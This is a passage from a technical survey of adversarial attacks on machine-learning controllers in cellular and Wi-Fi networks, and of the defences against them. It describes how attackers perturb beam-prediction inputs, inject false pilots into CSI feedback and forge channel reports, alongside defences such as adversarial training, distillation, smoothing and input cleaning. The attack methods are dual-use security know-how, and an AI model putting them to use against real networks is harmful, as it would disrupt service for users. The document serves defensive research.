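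A full sweep would be a useful comparison, and it is almost immune to perturbations this small. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 1 percent, the strongest-beam rule picks the wrong beam only when the best two are within about 2 percent of each other, or 0.09 dB, a difference no user would notice. The weakness therefore comes from inferring the 12 beams the phone did not measure.

The same results give reason to doubt the predictor even without an attacker. Kim and colleagues note that typical hardware cannot resolve changes as small as those in the attack. An ordinary measurement error of 1 dB changes the power by 26 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of about −6 dB. Around that ratio, random noise did about as much damage as the attack. A tester should therefore include realistic measurement errors in the clean runs.

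### What a transmitter could change

Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the neural network and the exact power the phone receives on all 24 beams. They also test weaker attackers, who know only the 12 measured values or take the order of the beams from the model's own scores. Relying on the model's scores makes the k-worst attack less effective, because the model learned to find the best beam and ranks the others unreliably.

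Even the weaker versions require the attacker to know the phone's readings before the attack begins. The base station sends its pilots (known reference signals) one beam at a time, so the attacker must calculate in advance a different transmit power for each time slot. An attacker who knew the phone's position and had a detailed model of the surroundings might estimate the readings, but a 1 dB error in the estimate would be larger than the perturbation itself.

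The direction of each change is a further obstacle. If the phone receives a pilot with power S and the attacker's signal with power J, it measures

P = S + J + 2√(SJ) cos φ

where φ is the phase difference between the two waves. If the attacker's signal is not synchronised with the pilot, the last term averages out and the reading can only rise. To lower it, the attacker has to make the waves partly cancel at the phone's antenna. At 28 GHz a quarter of a wavelength is 2.7 mm, and an error of that size in the path length is enough to turn cancellation into no reduction at all. The gradient generally asks for some readings to rise and others to fall, so an ordinary transmitter could produce only part of the perturbation.

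A test of an over-the-air attack should therefore allow only increases, δᵢ ≥ 0, unless the threat model includes a synchronised transmitter. This restriction may limit the attacker less than it seems to, because if the model divides its inputs by their total, raising 11 readings lowers the normalised value of the twelfth.

Software that alters stored readings can raise or lower them. In Khan and colleagues' system, the model runs at the base station and uses readings reported by phones. They tested attacks made with full knowledge of the model and attacks developed on a surrogate model, and they proposed a second neural network to clean the readings before the model uses them. In this system, a phone that reports false readings would mostly misdirect its own beam, while malicious software at the base station could misdirect every phone's beam.

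### Predicting beams from ray-traced signals

Two more studies used DeepMIMO, a public dataset of radio paths calculated by tracing rays through a virtual street or room. Their models take as input the pilot signal the base stations receive from the phone, instead of a list of beam powers.

Catak, Catak and Moldsvor (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G*, attacked such a model with FGSM and budgets between 0.01 and 0.1. The mean squared error of its predictions rose from 0.00021 to 0.00843, about 40 times as high. (The paper swaps the labels "normal" and "attacked" in this ratio.)

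In *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models*, Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) compared four attacks in an outdoor scene at 60 GHz and in indoor scenes at 60 and 2.5 GHz. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the basic iterative method, which also takes several small steps, and a variant that carries momentum from one step to the next. At ε = 0.1, FGSM produced an error of 0.0035 in the indoor 60 GHz scene, while the other three produced 0.0051 to 0.0052. In the 2.5 GHz scene, FGSM produced 0.0028 and the others 0.0067 to 0.0068.

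Kuzlu and colleagues call the basic iterative method the most successful attack, but its advantage appears at ε = 0.9, where the error reached about 0.5 outdoors and 0.2 indoors. At ε = 0.1, the momentum version did slightly more damage in both 60 GHz scenes. A budget of 0.9 is too large to be informative. The paper's sample inputs are complex numbers with a magnitude of about 0.8, so changing the real and imaginary parts by 0.9 each adds more than twice the signal's power, which amounts to jamming. At ε = 0.1, the added power is about 3 percent of the signal's, or −15 dB.

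Both papers also report that retraining or distillation reduces the error, but neither converts the error into a data rate. Catak and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict the rate each candidate beam would achieve. If an attack raises all the predicted rates equally, the error grows but the choice of beam stays the same. If it slightly raises the predicted rate for a wrong beam, the error is small but could misdirect the beam. A 40-fold increase in error therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the attack, but not how much the attack affects users.

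### Three places to alter a channel report

Many base stations with large antenna arrays calculate a beam for each phone instead of choosing from a fixed set, which requires channel state information (CSI) for every antenna. If the network uses separate frequencies for uplink and downlink, the base station cannot work out the downlink CSI from the phone's transmissions, so it sends pilot signals, and the phone measures them and reports the result.

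A full report would be long, so researchers have trained pairs of neural networks to shorten it. An encoder on the phone compresses the measurement and a decoder at the base station reconstructs it. In one recent design, the encoder turns 1,728 numbers into 208 bits. 3GPP has studied this kind of compression but left it out of the Release 19 list of uses for the radio link, so the attacks below provide no evidence about phones on sale.

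| Point of interference | Who could interfere | Why ordinary checks may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot signal | A transmitter the phone can hear | The phone correctly reports a wrong measurement |
| Compressed report | The phone, or software in its modem | The report has a valid format and comes from a real device |
| Decoder's input | A transmitter near the base station, or software inside it | Analogue values carry no error check, and software acts after the check |

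### False pilots

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) examined the first of these points in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*. They simulated a base station with 32 antennas at 2 GHz and an attacker with the same number. The attacker transmits only during the pilots. The phone estimates the channel from the mixture of the pilots and the attacker's signal, the encoder compresses the estimate, and all 208 bits of feedback reach the base station intact.

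The attacker knows the encoder, the decoder, the pilots and the phone's estimation method, but not the phone's current channel. Zhai and colleagues trained a neural network, called the adversarial perturbation generator, to create attack signals that maximise the error in the final reconstruction, averaged over many simulated channels. A limit of −4 dB on transmitted energy lets the attacker send 40 percent of the energy that the base station uses for its pilots.

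They measured the error as

NMSE = average of ‖H − Ĥ‖² / ‖H‖²

where H is the true channel and Ĥ the estimate or reconstruction. At 0 dB, the error is as large as the channel itself. The direction match runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the possible signal power that a beam based on Ĥ would deliver. The table covers an attacker whose direct path to the phone is ten times as strong as all the reflections together, at −4 dB.

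| Attacker's signal | Error on the phone, dB | Error at the base station, dB | Direction match | Rate, bit/s/Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 | −10.83 | 0.921 | 3.290 |
| Random noise | −16.30 | −10.31 | 0.911 | 3.277 |
| Copy of the pilots | −21.52 | −10.79 | 0.920 | 3.289 |
| Noise steered at the phone | −2.73 | −4.45 | 0.728 | 2.988 |
| Fixed signal, maximising the phone's error | 5.63 | −1.82 | 0.570 | 2.662 |
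| Fixed signal, maximising the final error | 2.89 | 0.62 | 0.480 | 2.421 |
| Generator | 2.80 | 0.84 | 0.485 | 2.429 |

The generator lowered the rate by 26 percent, while random noise lowered it by 0.4 percent. This comparison overstates the generator's advantage because the random noise spreads in all directions. Steered noise, which lowered the rate by 9 percent, is the better baseline. It reached the phone with almost the same energy as the generator's signal, so the remaining difference comes from the shape of the signal.

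The attack is also much stronger when it reaches the phone than its level of −4 dB, a factor of 0.4, would imply. Each pilot tone comes from one antenna of the base station, while the attacker can steer all 32 antennas at the phone. With such a strong direct path, steering multiplies the received power by about 29, a gain that an attacker with one antenna would not have. The simulation gives both transmitters equally good average paths, so the interference arrives with roughly 0.4 × 29, or 12, times the power of the pilots, which a network could probably notice.

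This also explains why the attack nearly fails when there is no direct path. An attacker who knows only the channel's statistics then has no direction to aim at, and the rate stayed at 3.223. When Zhai and colleagues gave the attacker exact knowledge of the channel from its antennas to the phone, the rate fell to 2.320. Keeping that knowledge up to date would be hard for a moving phone, since reflections change when the phone moves a fraction of a wavelength.

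Of the two fixed signals, the one that caused the larger error on the phone did less harm after reconstruction. A tester who attacks only the phone's estimate would find the 19 percent drop in the rate but miss the 26 percent drop.

Large reconstruction errors can still leave a usable connection. Under the generator's attack, the error at the base station was larger than the channel, yet the beam still delivered about half the possible power. The simulated users had a strong link, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB when the beam was perfectly aimed. At 0 dB, the same fall in the direction match would reduce the rate by about 39 percent instead of 26. When the attacker matched the full energy of the pilots, the rate on the strong link fell by 49 percent to 1.684.

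Retraining the encoder and decoder on false pilots lowered the error by 2.40 to 3.79 dB, even after the attacker adapted to the retrained models. In the −4 dB case above, however, the rate for users rose only from 2.429 to 2.586, which recovers less than a fifth of the loss. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate defence for each kind of attacker channel and each power level, but an operator could not know either in advance.

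### The first attack, and why coding matters

Six years earlier, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, attacked the decoder's input. They studied analogue feedback, in which the phone sends the encoder's output directly as radio amplitudes. An attacker's signal adds to these values on the way to the base station. With full knowledge of the decoder, they trained one fixed perturbation for all reports, which makes it universal in the sense used earlier.

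With only one thousandth of the report's power (−30 dB), the perturbation raised the reconstruction error by 8.94 dB (a factor of about 8) in a decoder trained with strong noise and by 14.03 dB (a factor of about 25) in one trained with weak noise. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect on either. Stronger compression made the system slightly more robust. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the decoder then relies more on what it learned in training and less on the values it receives.

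Digital feedback removes most of this weakness. The phone rounds the values to bits and adds error protection, so a faint signal usually changes no bits, and the base station can discard a report that fails the error check. Error protection, like encryption, does not stop false pilots. Zhai and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues from August 2026 that found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions studied. The 2020 result still matters for analogue feedback and for malicious software inside the base station, which could alter the values after the check.

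### Reports that the phone falsifies

A dishonest phone can disrupt beam selection by sending false channel reports, without a pilot attack or a learned model. *Poisoned Feedback* (2010) simulated a base station that sends one message to several receivers at once. Because the beam has to suit all of them, false reports from some receivers significantly degraded the service. Later work has targeted other parts of the report. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Timilsina and Krunz on the reported rank, the quantity that the phone inflated in the scheduling attack by Barker and colleagues.

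False reports can do more harm when a base station serves several devices on the same frequencies at the same moment. It then shapes each device's signal so that the others barely receive it, using

W = V(V†V)⁻¹

where each column of V comes from one device's report and W contains the antenna weights. All the reports go into the inverse, so one false column changes everyone's weights.

*WHACK* (Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this in Wi-Fi. The attacker overhears the other devices' reports, which Wi-Fi sends unencrypted, and computes a false report of its own that makes V†V nearly impossible to invert. Altering the report on 150 of 256 subchannels raised the victim's bit error rate to 0.5, equivalent to random guessing. The attacker's own connection stayed usable in the test with one victim, but its errors also rose in the test with three.

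Earlier studies assumed that the attacker sees the full channel, although real devices report a compressed version. Meneghello and colleagues found that this assumption overstates the damage by up to 60 percent. They used channel measurements from commercial routers in 20 positions, but calculated the attack's effect afterwards instead of running the attack live. The effect weakened at signal-to-noise ratios above about 25 dB.

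It is unclear how much of this applies to 5G. A 5G phone normally reports an entry from a standard list of beam patterns, which leaves an attacker less freedom than Wi-Fi's rotation angles. An attacker could in principle overhear the channel reports, because they travel in the two lowest layers of 3GPP signalling, which Karim, Bertino and colleagues (2026) describe as plaintext. Meneghello and colleagues suggest a learned feedback system as one countermeasure, because attackers would find it harder to predict the effect of a false report. That advantage disappears if the attacker knows the model, as in the attacks of 2020 and October 2026.

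### From a misaimed beam to a lost connection

A slightly misaimed beam shows up only as a lower rate. Link adaptation notices the weaker channel, chooses a slower setting, and the connection continues. If the beam misses the phone more widely, 5G has a separate procedure, beam failure recovery:

1. The phone regularly checks whether it could still decode the control channel on its current beam.
2. If the check fails a set number of times before a timer runs out, the phone declares beam failure.
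3. The phone looks for another beam whose reference signal is strong enough and contacts the base station on it through random access.
4. The base station answers, and data flows again on the new beam. If the attempts keep failing, the phone declares radio link failure.

Suppose the phone checks every 20 milliseconds, the limit is three failed checks, and finding and confirming a new beam takes another 40 milliseconds. The interruption then lasts about 100 milliseconds, long enough to span five packets of a voice call. A video viewer would not notice it, but someone playing a fast game might.

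The worst beam may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker. In the earlier example, a beam 25 dB below the best one would probably trigger recovery and delay the user by a tenth of a second. A beam 15 dB below the best still gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, at which the control channel usually works, so the phone stays on that beam and loses 69 percent of its rate for as long as the wrong prediction lasts. A tester should search for both the k worst beams and the weakest beam that does not trigger recovery.

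Regular full sweeps limit how long the base station can keep using a wrong beam. If the base station in Kim and colleagues' simulation measured all 24 beams in every tenth round and 12 in the others, it would average 13.2 measurements per round, only 10 percent more than the 12 the predictor needs. With a round every 20 milliseconds, a wrong beam would stay in use for at most 200 milliseconds before a sweep detected it. But the next altered prediction could restore the wrong beam 20 milliseconds later, unless the base station keeps the beam chosen by the sweep until the phone's signal weakens or a later sweep finds a better one.

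Sweeping gives less protection against false pilots, because an attacker who disturbs every pilot also disturbs every new measurement. The control channel often uses a wider beam than the data, so the phone's check may pass while the data beam points the wrong way. The studies of beam prediction and channel feedback described here evaluated each prediction or reconstruction separately, without simulating recovery or repeated sweeps. To measure the harm to users, a test has to run over many rounds and record how long each phone spends on a beam much worse than its best one, how often its beam fails, and how long each failure lasts.

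## Training controllers to withstand altered inputs

Developers can retrain a controller on the input changes that testers have found to mislead it. Retraining changes the model itself, so it can help even when a nearby transmitter distorts a value that the phone then correctly measures, encrypts and reports.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that keep the loss J low on average over recorded inputs x and correct answers y. Adversarial training uses the worst permitted version of each input instead:

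min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Finding the inner maximum is the same search that a tester runs in a worst-case test. In practice, the developer runs PGD or a similar method on a batch of inputs, trains the model on the altered inputs with the original correct answers, and repeats both steps because the updated model has different weak points.

In the earlier four-input example, an attack with ε = 0.012 reduced the margin from 0.05 to −0.01. Suppose adversarial training changes the weights from 2, −1, 0.5 and −1.5 to 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the margin on accurate inputs is now 0.045. The same attack then reduces the margin by 3ε instead of 5ε. This leaves a margin of 0.009, so the decision doesn't change.

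How well retraining works depends heavily on the perturbation budgets used in training. Chiejina and colleagues retrained their interference detectors with perturbed samples at a single budget, ε = 0.02, and attacked them with budgets of up to 0.1. The training barely helped the spectrogram detector and partly protected the one that uses performance counters. Gajjar and colleagues got their best results with seven budgets between 0.02 and 0.5. They altered each of 1,500 clean samples once at each budget, then trained on the 10,500 altered samples and the clean ones together. To defeat the retrained detector, the attacker had to increase the average perturbation distance by 0.16.

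The defence still failed against larger perturbations, reaching its limit at an average distance of 0.35, which is like shifting every pixel by about a third of the range from darkest to brightest. An attacker who could change the image that much could replay an old one instead, so this failure matters less than how the detector performs against small perturbations. The test also favoured the defence, because Gajjar and colleagues made the training samples with the same DenseNet surrogate that the attacker used. An operator would not know which surrogate an attacker had chosen.

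Two studies of beam prediction tested their defences only against the attacks used in training. Catak and colleagues used only FGSM. Under attack, their retrained model's predictions came close to those of the original model on unaltered inputs. They expected the defence to work against other attacks but did not test this. Kuzlu and colleagues trained on four attacks at several budgets and tested with the same four. In the indoor scene at 2.5 GHz, adversarial training cut the error under PGD at ε = 0.1 from 0.0068 to 0.0033. In 2026, Zhai and colleagues retrained channel-feedback models and tested them against an attacker who adapted to them. The retrained models recovered less than a fifth of the lost data rate.

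Training with too large a perturbation budget can teach the model to ignore useful measurements. If the budget is large enough to make two cells look equally strong, the altered readings no longer show which cell is better. The developer should therefore take the limit εᵢ for each input from the threat model and alter only the inputs an attacker can reach.

### Perturbed episodes in the replay buffer

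A reinforcement learner trains on its own experience because it has no correct answers to learn from. It records each state, the action taken, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer, and repeatedly samples these records to improve Q, its estimate of how good each action is.

Balakrishnan and colleagues first trained their cell-assignment xApp on ordinary episodes. They then altered the RSRP values with PGD, let the xApp act on the altered values, and recorded the results. They fine-tuned the xApp on these records, using several perturbation budgets. A developer can apply this method to a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

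In the earlier example of a false observation, a phone received cell A at −92 dBm and cell B at −96 dBm, but the attacker made the controller receive readings of −95 and −93. The controller moves the phone to B and gets a poor reward because B is really 4 dB weaker. After training on enough such records, it becomes less likely to move a phone to B when it receives this pair of readings.

The same readings can also be accurate, however, in which case B is 2 dB stronger and the phone should move. Suppose the reward is the number of decibels gained or lost, and a share p of the records with these readings comes from attacks. The expected reward for moving is then

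2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p

which is positive only if p is below one third. With a larger share of attacks in the buffer, the controller learns to keep the phone on A, and the phone loses 2 dB whenever the readings are accurate. The mix of episodes is thus an implicit assumption about how common attacks are. If attacks are rare in the live network, a buffer made up mostly of perturbed episodes will make the controller too cautious.

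### Penalising a change of action

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, from September 2026, divides robust reinforcement learning into methods that train against an attack and methods that add a penalty to the training objective. The second approach, regularised training, minimises

ordinary loss + κR

where R is the penalty and κ sets its weight. For a set of RSRP values P, Balakrishnan and colleagues used

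R = max{ max over P′ in B(P) and a ≠ a* of [Q(P′, a) − Q(P′, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the action the controller scores highest given P, B(P) is the set of permitted alterations of P, and c is a safety margin. The penalty compares the score of a* with that of the highest-scoring other action under the worst alteration. Suppose a* scores 10 and the other action scores 8 on accurate readings, but the worst alteration changes the scores to 8.5 and 9. The penalty is then 0.5, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. With c = 1, the penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least 1 under the worst alteration.

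If the inner maximum is below zero, no permitted alteration of P can change the action. PGD cannot prove that the maximum is below zero, because it may miss the worst alteration. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that their regularised model comes with guarantees on performance loss, but leave a rigorous analysis of such guarantees to future work.

A developer can prove that a decision is safe from every permitted perturbation by calculating bounds on the network's outputs instead of searching for the worst input. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for the score of every action. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bounds of this kind that hold for every permitted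 perturbation. If the preferred action scores between 7 and 9 and the alternative between 5 and 6.5, the decision is safe. If the alternative's range reaches 7.5, the two ranges overlap, and the decision may still be safe but the calculation can't prove it. The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so the method is harder to use on large networks.

Even a proof that small alterations won't change a controller's action covers only some inputs. A controller that changes its action must have a point where it switches, and a small alteration can always push inputs close to that point across it. Reducing the penalty to zero everywhere would produce a controller that always takes the same action. The proof also doesn't show whether the original action was good. A controller that sends a phone to a crowded cell on accurate readings could be proven to do the same on altered ones.

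The penalty also treats all changes of action alike, however little harm they do. Some newer methods consider the consequences. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, one of them, WocaR-RL, trains a second network to estimate each action's worst-case reward.

### Results for handover and anti-jamming

In the handover study, both adversarial and regularised training raised the coverage rate under attack by about 15 percent compared with the undefended xApp. A 15 percent gain would almost exactly cancel the 13 percent loss from the white-box attack at 9 dB, since 0.87 × 1.15 = 1.00. It would still leave the coverage rate 14 percent below normal after the largest loss reported for attacks on the RSRP values, which was about 25 percent.

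At a budget of 21 dB, the xApp with regularised training still outperformed the undefended one, but the adversarially trained xApp did not. Regularised training also helped when the attacker could alter only some devices' readings, although the training had assumed that every reading could change. Balakrishnan and colleagues used PGD for both training and testing, so the study does not show how either defence would perform against a different search method.

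The result at 21 dB needs further investigation because shifts of that size leave little reliable information about which cell is stronger. The regularised xApp may have learned to rely less on RSRP and to spread devices more evenly across cells. Random noise raised the coverage rate of the strongest-signal rule in much the same way. A tester could check this by giving the xApp random RSRP values. If the coverage rate hardly changes, the xApp is mostly ignoring the measurements, and its performance on accurate readings has probably suffered.

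Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) later applied regularised training to a single radio link under jamming in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*. They simulated a receiver that measures the jamming on five channels with a bounded error, then selects a channel every 3 milliseconds and the transmit power and modulation every millisecond. Their first method uses almost the same penalty as the handover study and finds the worst measurement error with 20 steps of PGD. The replay buffer stores the true states, and the search alters them only when they are used for training. The second method calculates bounds on each action's score and adds a penalty whenever the preferred action's range overlaps with another's.

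Both methods performed only slightly worse than a controller with perfect measurements. The PGD version fluctuated a little, while the bounds-based version stayed stable within the error it was designed for. The 93 percent throughput gain that the paper highlights comes from choosing the channel and the power at different intervals, not from the defences. The neural networks had only three layers of 32 neurons and a few inputs, so calculated bounds may be much less useful for an xApp that reads 300 RSRP values. There is still little evidence on cellular controllers. Lu and colleagues note that earlier surveys of O-RAN security did not evaluate the robustness of learning agents.

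### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains a classifier twice to make its output change more smoothly. The model calculates a score zᵢ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, and a high value makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first model, the teacher, at a high temperature, then trains a second model, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities, such as 0.95 for "interference" and 0.05 for "no interference". These probabilities contain more information than a plain label because they show how close an input is to the other category. In operation, the student runs at T = 1.

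The change of temperature can make the gradient too small for an attacker to use. Two scores must differ by about 59 to produce probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at T = 20. At T = 1, the same scores give the second category a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Software can round the resulting gradient to zero, and FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, then leaves the input unchanged. Kuzlu and colleagues also note that distillation lowers the gradients towards zero, which makes the usual attack objective impractical.

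The decision can still be vulnerable because the scores still change with the input. An attacker who knows the model can follow the gradient of the scores instead of that of the probabilities. An attacker who doesn't can train a surrogate on the student's decisions and use the surrogate's gradients. Gajjar and colleagues think this is why distillation did so little to stop their attack. Distillation increased the average perturbation distance the attack needed by only 0.05 over the undefended detector, while adversarial training increased it by 0.16.

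Chiejina and colleagues had reported much better results in 2024. At ε = 0.1, distillation raised the spectrogram detector's accuracy from zero to 96 percent and the counter-based detector's from 3.7 to 98.3 percent. On the radio testbed, throughput and block errors returned nearly to their levels without an attack. Distillation clearly outperformed adversarial training in this study.

The two studies reached opposite rankings partly because Chiejina and colleagues trained their adversarial baseline at only one small perturbation budget. They also do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations for the distilled models. If they reused the old ones, the test shows only that perturbations made for one model did not work on another. If they recomputed them, distillation may have weakened FGSM and PGD by hiding the gradient. In both cases, an attack through a surrogate model would have been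 a harder test.

Results for beam predictors show that distillation can also have a drawback. The table gives the mean squared error that Kuzlu and colleagues measured under PGD in the indoor scene at 2.5 GHz.

| ε | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0.0026 |
| 0.05 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| 0.08 | 0.0051 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 |
| 0.10 | 0.0068 | 0.0033 | 0.0026 |

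The distilled model's error hardly changes with the budget. It is probably close to the model's error without an attack, which would mean that distillation reduced accuracy on clean inputs. At ε = 0.03, the distilled model did worse than the undefended one. Kuzlu and colleagues conclude that distillation is the better defence in this scene from ε = 0.08 upwards, but under PGD it outperforms adversarial training only at 0.10. In the outdoor scene, distillation lowered the error under the basic iterative method at ε = 0.1 from 0.0119 to 0.0056.

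In November 2026, Khan and colleagues found that a distilled beam predictor remained vulnerable to strong perturbations. It was 15 to 20 percent less accurate on average than a predictor whose inputs first passed through a neural network trained to remove perturbations. That comparison may overstate the benefit of the input-cleaning network, because the white-box attack used the beam predictor's gradients and did not account for the cleaning step.

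### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of the same input, adds different random noise to each copy, and chooses the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts every copy by the same amount, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. This makes it possible to issue a certificate for a particular input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes that is greater than one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

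r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With noise of 2 dB on each reading and a share of 90 percent, r is 2 × 1.28 = 2.56 dB.

The certificate covers every attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. The more inputs an attacker can alter, the smaller the change to each one that the certificate covers, because the Euclidean length combines all the changes. Shifting six readings by 1 dB each makes a change of length √6 ≈ 2.45, which is within the limit, but shifting seven brings the length to 2.65, which exceeds it. An attacker who alters all 300 RSRP values equally could exceed the limit by changing each one by 0.15 dB.

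The extra model runs are a problem in a fast control loop. The operator has to estimate the share p from a finite number of runs. Even if all n runs give the same answer, the operator can be 99.9 percent confident only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). Chiejina and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds for one run of their spectrogram model and 2.35 milliseconds for one run of their counter-based model. If the runs take place one after another, a one-second loop has time for 11 spectrogram runs after collecting and processing data. Even if all 11 agree, they support a certificate of less than 0.1σ, which is almost worthless. The counter-based model has time for about 400 runs, which can support a certificate of 2.1σ if they all agree.

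Running many copies in parallel would shorten the delay but require more computing power. The operator could also calculate certificates on recorded inputs before deployment and use fewer votes in operation. This would show how robust the model typically is but would not certify each live decision.

Wireless researchers have mainly applied smoothing to models that identify a signal's modulation. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) uses it as a certified defence and reports that the amount of smoothing must balance accuracy against robustness. Received signals already contain noise, which smoothing increases slightly. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes a variant for the same task. None of the studies of handover, interference detection or beam prediction described here tested smoothing. Gajjar and colleagues chose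 adversarial training and distillation because neither delays decisions.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work per decision | Likely cost on accurate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A search for each altered sample | None | Overly cautious decisions if attacks are rare |
| Regularised training | A search or bounds calculation at each update | None | Slower response to real changes near a switching point |
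| Distillation | Training two models | None | Possibly a higher error, as in the 2.5 GHz beam test |
| Randomised smoothing | Usually training with added noise | Tens to thousands of model runs | Less precise decisions because of the noise |

Of the drawbacks of hardening, the loss of performance on accurate inputs is the least well documented. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not quantify the coverage rate of their hardened xApps when there is no attack. Even a small loss could outweigh the benefit, because a controller receives accurate readings most of the time. If hardening lowers the normal coverage rate by 2 percent and raises it by 15 percent under attack, attacks would have to be under way about 12 percent of the time for the average coverage rate to break even. An operator should know the size of this loss, even if it accepts the loss to avoid the worst outcomes.

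The computation needed for training is easier to estimate. The data set that Gajjar and colleagues used grew eightfold. They measured 4 seconds for one FGSM perturbation with DenseNet. At that rate, producing 10,500 altered samples one at a time would take almost 12 hours. Zhao and colleagues used 20 PGD steps per update, which adds roughly 20 gradient calculations for each sample. This is manageable for a small xApp, but the developer has to repeat the work whenever a new version of the model goes into use.

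Training against more attacks takes longer. Kuzlu and colleagues warn that a robust model has to be trained on every attack type with different settings, and Khan and colleagues add that adversarial training often overfits to the examples it uses. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes hardened agents as losing less performance to attacks of the same kind as those used in training. Training on one attack at more perturbation budgets therefore does not replace training on a different kind of attack, and the developer should keep at least one kind out of the training data for the final test.

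## Checking inputs and limiting damage during operation

A hardened controller can still fail against an attack that its training did not cover. An operator can therefore add safeguards that check the measurements going into the running controller and restrict the decisions coming out. The table lists these safeguards in the order they apply, from input to output.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | Evidence |
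|---|---|---|
| Limits on writing to shared data | Applications that have no need to write | Engineering advice |
| Signed telemetry | Changes made after the sender signs | Engineering advice |
| Protected execution | Tampering with a running application | Testbed attacks for memory checks, advice for secure enclaves |
| Input cleaning | Changes that resemble those in its training data | Simulated attacks that ignore the cleaner |
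| Anomaly detection | Reports that do not fit their context | Simulated and emulated attacks |
| Limits on actions | Large or sudden harmful decisions | Mostly simulations without an attacker |
| Fallback to a fixed rule | Continued harm from a misled controller | A testbed without an attacker, a simulation with one |

### Controlling who can write and run

Under least privilege, each application gets only the access its task requires. An xApp that only needs to read cell loads cannot overwrite them, which blocks the simplest attack through the RIC's database. The rule does not stop attacks by an application whose task includes writing, such as the data-processing rApp that Gajjar and colleagues describe. An operator can reduce this risk by making raw measurements read-only for every application and storing each one's results separately. A controller can then compare a processed value with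 the original.

With signed telemetry, the base station attaches a cryptographic signature to each report. If the signature stays with the value in the database, the xApp can check it just before using the value and detect changes made by an intermediary or another application. The signature also has to cover the time of the measurement, or an attacker could replay an old report. An application that averages several reports has to sign the result itself, so the controller must trust that application. Signatures don't protect against a malicious cell that signs false reports or a transmitter that distorts what a phone measures.

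None of the experiments described here tested signed telemetry or a secure enclave on a running RIC. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025) did test a way to detect tampering with an xApp. Every five seconds, the RIC sends the xApp a random number. The xApp combines it with the contents of its own program memory and returns a short fingerprint (hash) of the result. The RIC compares this with the hash of a trusted copy.

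The check caught every code injection in the experiment and took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte after the first round. An xApp that was malicious from the start would pass, because the trusted copy contains the same code. An intruder might also pass the check by keeping a clean copy of the memory and computing the hash from that copy.

The same framework searches incoming E2 messages for 100 known attack patterns. It found all of them and took an average of 0.13 milliseconds to check a telemetry message. A false RSRP value in an otherwise normal message doesn't match any of these patterns, so other safeguards have to deal with it.

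### Cleaning altered inputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A developer can train one on pairs of altered and original inputs so that it learns to recover the original, and on unaltered inputs so that it learns to leave them unchanged. In operation, every measurement passes through the autoencoder before it reaches the controller, which does not need to be retrained.

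Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, applied this defense to the four-cell power allocation system from the earlier attacks. The larger of their two networks, with M-MMSE beamforming, exceeded the 500 mW limit on 9.15 percent of unaltered inputs. PGD raised that share to 99.27 percent, and the autoencoder reduced it to 24.01 percent. The autoencoder added 0.87 milliseconds to a prediction that took 1.25 milliseconds.

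The autoencoder also raised this network's share of allocations over the limit on unaltered inputs, from 9.15 to 20.64 percent. Attacks would have to affect about 13 percent of inputs before the autoencoder reduced the total number of violations. With maximum-ratio beamforming, the autoencoder lowered the share on unaltered inputs from 5.97 to 2.69 percent.

The ten-step PGD attack could shift each device's reported position by about 103 metres in a cell 250 metres wide, whereas the attacks of Manoj and colleagues shifted positions by less than 60 centimetres. An operator could probably detect many errors as large as 103 metres by comparing the reported position with the signal's travel time.

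The autoencoder may also discard useful information, which counting violations would not reveal. Its layers are all linear and the narrowest has 16 units, so it can pass on at most 16 independent values, while the positions of 20 devices make up 40 coordinates. If the devices move independently, the autoencoder cannot reproduce all their positions accurately. Replacing every input with the same typical layout might also keep the total power below 500 mW, but the allocation would no longer suit the actual users. A test of input cleaning should therefore measure data rates as well as violations.

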